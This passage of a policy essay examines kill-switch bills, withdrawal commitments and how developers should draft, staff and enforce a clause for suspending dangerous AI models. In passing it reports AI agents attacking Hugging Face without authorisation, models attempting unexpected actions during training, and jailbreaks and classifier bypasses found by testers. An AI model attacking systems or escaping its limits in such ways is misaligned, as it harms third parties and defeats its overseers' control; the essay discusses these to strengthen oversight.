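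The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. Its House version would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to The Standard's summary, developers couldn't deploy unreleased systems during the pause, or modify or fine-tune covered systems, but the summary mentions no duty to withdraw systems already on sale. Unless the bill makes an exception for safety repairs, a developer might be free to keep serving a model with broken safeguards but not to retrain it. Neither this bill nor the separate AI Emergency Button Act has become law.

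California came close to requiring a shutdown ability in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model in place before they began training it. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative that the developer controlled, so it didn't extend to weights that others had downloaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The R Street Institute, a think tank that often opposes regulation, quotes his objection that the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" without regard to how risky a system's use was. In a September 2026 order, Newsom asked experts to consider a kill switch. This doesn't contradict his earlier objection, which was mainly to the bill's scope. The order doesn't require any developer to build a kill switch. The British government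 has declined to create a shutdown power.

| Measure | Status on 4 December 2026 | Effect on a model already in use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | The Commission can have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU |
| California, SB 53 | In force | The developer must report critical incidents and follow its own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer must report safety incidents within 72 hours |
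| US export controls | In force; lifted for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The government can require a licence for foreign users, though its power over remote access is doubtful |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | The government could order a shutdown after a covered incident |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced; under revision | Audits and incident reports |
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | None |
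| Newsom's order of September 2026 | Asks experts for advice | None so far |

### Who should hold the switch

Jack Clark of Anthropic wants the law to require a kill switch that third parties can verify. He said the industry is only pressing the accelerator and has no brake, according to Euro.cz's *Spojené státy chtějí „vypínač“ pro nebezpečnou umělou inteligenci*. He exaggerates about ordinary products, since Anthropic withdrew two models in an evening. His claim is closer to the truth for agents that developers run internally, as OpenAI's nine-day delay in July showed.

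Verification is the more valuable half of his proposal. Developers have published impressive figures for how fast they can stop a model, but outsiders mostly can't verify them. The AI Kill Switch Act would only partly solve this, because it requires officials to check compliance after an emergency order and lets them investigate at other times, but doesn't require a test beforehand. An inspector who watched a company rehearse a withdrawal every year would discover a forgotten cloud partner hosting the model before an emergency occurred.

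Klaassen and Frazier object that it is unclear who would use a kill switch. The AI Kill Switch Act names the Secretary of Homeland Security, a political appointee, which is not reassuring after June's export order. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the order arrived, and that the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated it. Even if politics played no part in the decision, the company had reason to suspect that it did. A few days before the order, Amodei had proposed that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for an appeal but doesn't require an independent assessment.

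Klaassen and Frazier also ask what a switch would turn off and when using it would be justified. The bill only partly settles these questions. It lists four abilities but does not define "shut down", and its definition of an AI system is wide enough to include products built on a model. An order could therefore leave unclear whether a customer's software must stop or may switch to another model. The bill allows officials to act only after an incident, which rules out some of the cases in which acting would be most justified.

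These are strong objections to giving officials a loosely defined power to shut models down. They are much weaker objections to requiring developers to have a working switch, because Congress could pass that requirement now and settle the rules for government orders later. Officials may be tempted to use the switches once every developer has a reliable one. Clear limits on who may order a shutdown would protect developers better than refusing to require switches, which offers little protection because the government ended access to Fable 5 without a law requiring them.

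### What a promise adds to the law

A developer can promise to act on findings that the law doesn't cover. If the AI Kill Switch Act passed unchanged, a tester's proof that a model could help make a weapon would not be grounds for an emergency order, but it could trigger the developer's commitment. A developer can also promise to treat a break-in during a test like any other break-in, and to withdraw a model worldwide even when the European Commission could require withdrawal only in Europe.

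Reporting deadlines are also too long to prevent harm. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, so a dangerous model could stay on sale for two weeks before the state heard about the incident, and officials would still have no power under SB 53 to order the model's withdrawal. Much of what developers report may also stay secret. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws, so customers might learn about an incident only if the company had promised to tell them.

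A published trigger could also improve a developer's dealings with officials. In June the White House wanted Fable 5 withdrawn and Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor, but they had no agreed standard for settling the matter. If Anthropic had published a trigger, the two sides could at least have argued about whether Amazon's finding met it. Officials might have ignored the trigger, but they would have had to explain why it was inadequate.

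The law may also discourage firm promises. SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking a commitment in its framework but not for omitting a commitment to withdraw a model, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to write "may" instead of "will". A legislature that wants firm promises could require each framework to state which findings will lead to a withdrawal and how soon, and let the developer choose the findings and the deadline.

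## Writing the commitment into a safety framework

Lawyers drafting a developer's commitment to withdraw a dangerous model will probably start from an existing text. An obvious candidate is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and was released for anyone to copy. It follows the EU's Code of Practice closely.

### What METR's sample provides

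The sample has one sentence about withdrawing models already in use. If the developer assesses a released model and finds that its risk is unacceptable, or soon may be, the developer "will restrict, withdraw, or recall the model as necessary". It must then repeat the assessment before going ahead. This is clearer than either of OpenAI's frameworks because it plainly covers released models and uses the word "will".

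However, the sentence has no deadline, doesn't name anyone to make the decision, and applies only once the developer's own assessment has found the risk. Elsewhere the sample divides responsibility among four roles. A board committee oversees risk, and the head of research or product "owns" it. A manager with no responsibility for the risky business gives support and monitors the work, and internal auditors check it. This division is sensible, except that the risk owner also manages the response to serious incidents, so the executive whose product might be shut down would lead the response.

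The sample also gives developers a long time to deal with related models. A developer may assess a new model more lightly if it is at least as safe as an older "safe reference model". If the older model loses that status, for example because monitoring shows that it is dangerous, the developer has six months to find another reference model or fully assess the new model. It could keep selling the new model during that time, even though the main argument for that model's safety no longer held.

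METR wrote in a November 2025 version of the sample that it did not believe the text was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. A developer that copies the sample will have a framework that roughly meets the EU Code, but will have to write most of a withdrawal clause itself.

### The parts of a clause

The commitment should cover everything the developer runs, rather than a list of products. A list is easier to check, but it goes out of date with each release and tends to omit internal use, where OpenAI's agents were running when they attacked Hugging Face. The commitment should also cover resellers. A developer can promise this only if its contracts require resellers to shut the model down, so it should sign those contracts before it publishes the clause.

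The withdrawal trigger should list specific findings and name who besides the developer can establish them. If it uses a number, outsiders must be able to measure it too. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal for shared limits on future models, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. A trigger based on such figures would look objective, but only the developer would know when its model had reached it.

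A clause can require suspension as the first response every time, or it can let the developer choose from several measures. Letting the developer choose avoids needless shutdowns, but a developer under pressure may choose something too weak. Suspension should therefore be the default, and the developer should be able to substitute a restriction only if earlier tests have shown that it works.

A single deadline for the whole process is simpler, but separate deadlines for each stage show which team was late. Either way, the clause must define when the time starts. It should start when a report arrives at a published address, because otherwise a developer gains time by leaving its messages unread.

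A developer should base its deadlines for products on the longest time taken in its rehearsals, plus a margin. If it promises a deadline it can't meet, its staff may put off confirming a danger to avoid starting the countdown. In an incident during training in September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But this was a research job on OpenAI's own systems, with no customers depending on it, so these times don't show that a developer could meet equally short deadlines for a product.

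The clause should require isolation of the weights if the danger is confirmed, set a date for reviewing whether to keep them, and make any deletion subject to legal duties to preserve evidence.

Customers need to know which model is being suspended, when, and what will replace it. Officials also need to know what the danger is. Announcing a jailbreak before the suspension would encourage attackers to use it while they still can, so most customers should be told only when the suspension begins, though hospitals and similar users may need some warning. METR's sample is a useful guide for later reporting. It requires updates to the authorities at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

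The model's return can depend on a fixed period, somebody's judgement or evidence. A fixed period is arbitrary, and judgement alone is easy to sway. OpenAI applied a more definite condition after its September training pause. It resumed on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The standard should be at least as high for returning a model to millions of users. The developer should explain in writing why the danger has gone and what result would show that it hasn't.

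Exceptions are reasonable for essential services that need time to switch to an alternative, for research on isolated copies of the model, and for court orders. Each exception should have an end date. The developer should also publish the list of exempt customers before an emergency, because it could otherwise use an exception for "critical customers" to keep serving those who pay the most.

A developer must be able to amend the clause as it learns. METR's sample calls for a review at least once a year and after any serious incident or near miss that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable. This is sensible, but it means the developer may be rewriting its rule while deciding whether to obey it. The Next Web reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The new version may well be stricter. A clause can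 allow for either outcome by letting stricter amendments take effect immediately and weaker ones only after a notice period.

METR's sample allows developers to publish summaries that leave out sensitive details. A developer has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but it should always publish how long each stage took, since those times hardly ever need to be hidden.

### Who may stop a model

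A chief executive can order every team to act and call the head of a cloud company at any hour. But the same person is responsible for revenue and often owns a large stake in the company. A clause that lets only the chief executive decide also fails whenever that person can't be reached.

Anthropic's old policy paired the chief executive with a safety officer. The officer brings expertise and makes a warning harder to ignore, but "joint decision" is ambiguous. It could mean that both must agree to withdraw a model, which lets the chief executive block the withdrawal, or that both must agree to keep serving it, which lets the safety officer force one. The clause should say that the model goes offline unless both agree to keep it. It should also require the board's consent before anyone dismisses the officer, since the chief executive could otherwise replace an officer who disagrees.

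A board can overrule both, and most of its members don't run the product. But boards meet infrequently and depend on what executives tell them, so they are badly placed to act in the first few hours and better suited to deciding whether a model should return. The clause should let the board order a withdrawal that executives have refused, and should require that confirmed reports go straight to a board committee.

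The fastest arrangement is to let an on-call officer suspend the model first and justify it later. OpenAI does something similar in its research. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that either a researcher or a monitoring system can tell the company's Control Room to stop a job, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. According to Raj, all requests are refused if Control Room becomes unavailable. OpenAI hasn't published how often false alarms have stopped work, so it is hard to judge how reliably people and monitors stop the right jobs.

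Suspending a product by mistake would do more harm than stopping research by mistake, but it may still do less harm than waiting. In the earlier invented example, suspending the model until a second test was finished was expected to do less harm than leaving it on sale.

The officer needs a written assurance that nobody will punish them for suspending the model in good faith, or they will not use the power. The second person who approves a full shutdown can be the engineer on duty. The suspension should last until somebody lifts it, because if it expired automatically, executives could restore the model by not meeting.

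Under the best clause, the on-call officer suspends the model, the chief executive and safety officer decide what to do next, and only a board committee can restore it.

### Who holds the whole picture at OpenAI

An officer can act only on the warnings they receive. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and concluded that no single team now had a complete view of those risks.

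On 18 August the outlet added an update in which OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI gave the same statement to ETV Bharat, which published it in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Next Web admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and according to The Next Web, nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams now handle the separate risks.

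If OpenAI is right, Jain is the person with the full picture. Having one named person helps, but someone who receives three separate reports may miss a pattern that a team working on all of them would notice. Her independence also matters. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. If Jain reports to that vice-president, the executive who hears her warnings is also responsible for research progress. In METR's sample, different managers hold these two jobs.

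There is also a good argument for spreading the work across engineering teams. The Next Web points out that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with the engineers may get problems fixed sooner. OpenAI's leaders failed to connect the warning signs from late May with the security incident in early July, even though by either account the central team still existed then.

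A withdrawal clause should therefore work however the company arranges its teams. It should name one role, with deputies, that receives every serious warning about a model and has the power to suspend that model. An outsider could test this by asking the company who could, on a Saturday night, list all the unresolved warnings about its best-selling model.

### How weak wording fails

Suppose a developer's framework contains this invented clause: "Where appropriate, we may restrict or withdraw a model that we determine to pose an unacceptable risk. We may revise this policy from time to time."

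Suppose an outside tester reports that the model will help almost anyone attack a water company. Six weeks later the developer is still investigating, and the clause doesn't yet apply because only the developer can "determine" that the risk is unacceptable. When its staff finally confirm the danger, executives decide that withdrawal isn't "appropriate" because a large customer is about to renew its contract. Even if withdrawal were appropriate, they "may" withdraw the model, so they could still choose not to. If the tester complains publicly, the developer can raise its threshold for unacceptable risk the same day.

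The developer has kept a dangerous model on sale for six weeks without breaking its promise. Fixing one phrase wouldn't have helped much. The executives could still have relied on "where appropriate" if the promise had said "will" instead of "may", and they could have avoided a 24-hour withdrawal deadline by delaying the finding that triggered it.

Real documents contain similar wording. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI explains that it judges at each stage whether a model's protections are sufficient, and that these judgements "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group". A reader can't tell whether the group reviews all of them or hardly any. The Preparedness Framework gives the group a more definite role, so this may just be loose drafting in a blog post, but wording this loose isn't acceptable in a framework.

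### A model clause

The following text is an illustration. No developer has adopted it, and a real clause would need definitions of terms such as "credible".

> 1. This clause covers every model we serve to customers, to our own staff or through resellers.
> 2. A trigger occurs when our staff or a tester on our public list confirms that a model (a) gives broad help with major cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons beyond what our named comparison models give, or (b) attacks systems without authorisation.
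> 3. We will check every credible report within 24 hours of receiving it.
> 4. Within 2 hours of a trigger, the on-call safety officer will suspend the model, or impose a restriction that earlier tests have shown to be enough. Resellers will do the same within 6 hours of the trigger.
> 5. We will notify customers and authorities within 24 hours of a trigger and publish a timeline within 30 days.
> 6. An independent tester will report within 7 days. If the tester confirms the danger, we will isolate the weights.
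> 7. Only the board's safety committee may restore the model, after an independent tester has confirmed that the danger is gone and we have published our reasons.
> 8. Listed hospitals and emergency services may keep access for 48 hours, except under 2(b).
> 9. Amendments that weaken this clause take effect after 90 days and never apply to reports already received.

The six hours for resellers should be realistic, since Anthropic and its partners cut off Fable 5 in less than five.

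### The clause in use

In a hypothetical case, a security firm emails the developer at 6 p.m. on a Friday and reports that it got the model to write working attacks on billing software that many companies use. By Saturday afternoon, the developer's staff have reproduced one of the attacks in 2 of 30 attempts, but they can't agree whether the comparison models could have written it too. At the 24-hour deadline, they record that they have checked the report and need to do more work.

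No listed tester is free until Monday. At noon on Tuesday, a tester confirms that the comparison models can't write the attacks. The on-call officer suspends the model by 2 p.m., and the last reseller stops serving it by 6 p.m. The developer met every deadline in the clause, but attackers could have used the model for four days after the report.

The faulty part is item 3, which sets a deadline for checking a report but no consequence if the check is inconclusive. It should read:

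> 3. We will check every credible report within 24 hours of receiving it. If by then we have reproduced the reported behaviour even once and have not ruled out the danger, a trigger has occurred.

| Invented incident, hours after the report | Original clause | Revised clause |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reproduce one attack | 20 | 20 |
| Trigger | 90 | 24 |
| Developer suspends its own service | 92 | 26 |
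| Last reseller stops | 96 | 30 |

The revision saves 66 hours. A rumour still can't cause a suspension, because staff must first reproduce the behaviour, but the developer will suspend some harmless models. Suppose three inconclusive checks a year lead to a suspension. In the earlier example, withdrawal was worthwhile if the chance of danger was at least 15%, so the revised rule would be worthwhile if the model were dangerous in about one in seven of these cases, or roughly one every two years. The developer can reduce false alarms by paying testers to be available at weekends, which the original clause gave it no reason to do.

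The rest of the clause works. A second tester confirms the danger within a week of the suspension, and the developer isolates the weights. The developer then trains a classifier to block the attacks, but the tester gets past the first version in an afternoon, so the board committee refuses to restore the model. The second version stops the attacks, and the model returns to service 17 days after the suspension, with a published explanation.

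### Questions for an outside reader

Someone judging a developer's clause can ask:

- Does it cover internal use, resellers and fine-tuned versions?
- Can anybody outside the company establish that a trigger has occurred?
- What happens if the company hasn't made up its mind by the deadline?
- Does each deadline start at an event that an outsider could date?
- Who can suspend the model at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and who can reverse that decision?
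- What evidence must the company publish before the model returns?
- Which customers are exempt, and for how long?
- Could the company weaken the clause today and apply the new version to a report it received yesterday?
- What would the company lose if it broke the promise?

### Making the promise costly to break

Voluntary promises seldom include a way to enforce them. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's proposal for shared limits leaves open how anyone would enforce them. In the earlier hypothetical example, the developer gained $0.8 billion by keeping a dangerous model on sale. To deter this, a penalty would have to exceed that amount or threaten something the company values as much.

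An audit makes it more likely that somebody will notice a broken promise. Outside reviewers already get considerable access. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In November OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other organisations "deep access" to its models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The tasks ITPro describes concern training, alignment and monitoring, and don't include checking whether OpenAI could or would withdraw a product. An auditor of a withdrawal clause should watch a rehearsal of the withdrawal, compare the company's log of incoming reports with when it acted, and be free to publish the results without the company's approval.

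Contracts can set a financial penalty for breaking the promise. If the invented developer owed each of 2,000 business customers $500,000 for missing a withdrawal deadline, breaking its promise would cost $1 billion, which is more than it would gain. But customers who want to keep using the model may not claim the money, so it would be better to let an independent trustee collect it. The developer could also give its resellers the right to stop serving the model once a deadline has passed, which would get some customers off the dangerous model without waiting for a court.

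Employees are often the only people who know that a deadline has passed. Under METR's sample, the developer promises not to retaliate against staff who share information they believe is true about a model's systemic risks with the authorities. A withdrawal clause should extend this protection to staff who go to the board or the auditor. It should also protect outside evaluators. The sample already bars retaliation against evaluators who follow certain rules, but it generally allows the developer to delay publication of their findings for up to 30 business days, or about six weeks, which is much longer than the whole invented incident.

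The law on false statements can be hard to use against a company that breaks a promise, because the company may have meant it at the time. A statement about the present or the past is easier to prove false, so the clause could require a senior executive to sign one every three months. It would give the date and result of the last rehearsal and confirm that no credible report has gone unchecked for more than 24 hours. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks, so signing a false statement could lead to penalties there. Customers or investors who relied on the statement might also sue.

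California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The allegations are unproven. A developer that had kept its promise could answer such a claim much better if it had dated logs, signed statements and an auditor's report.
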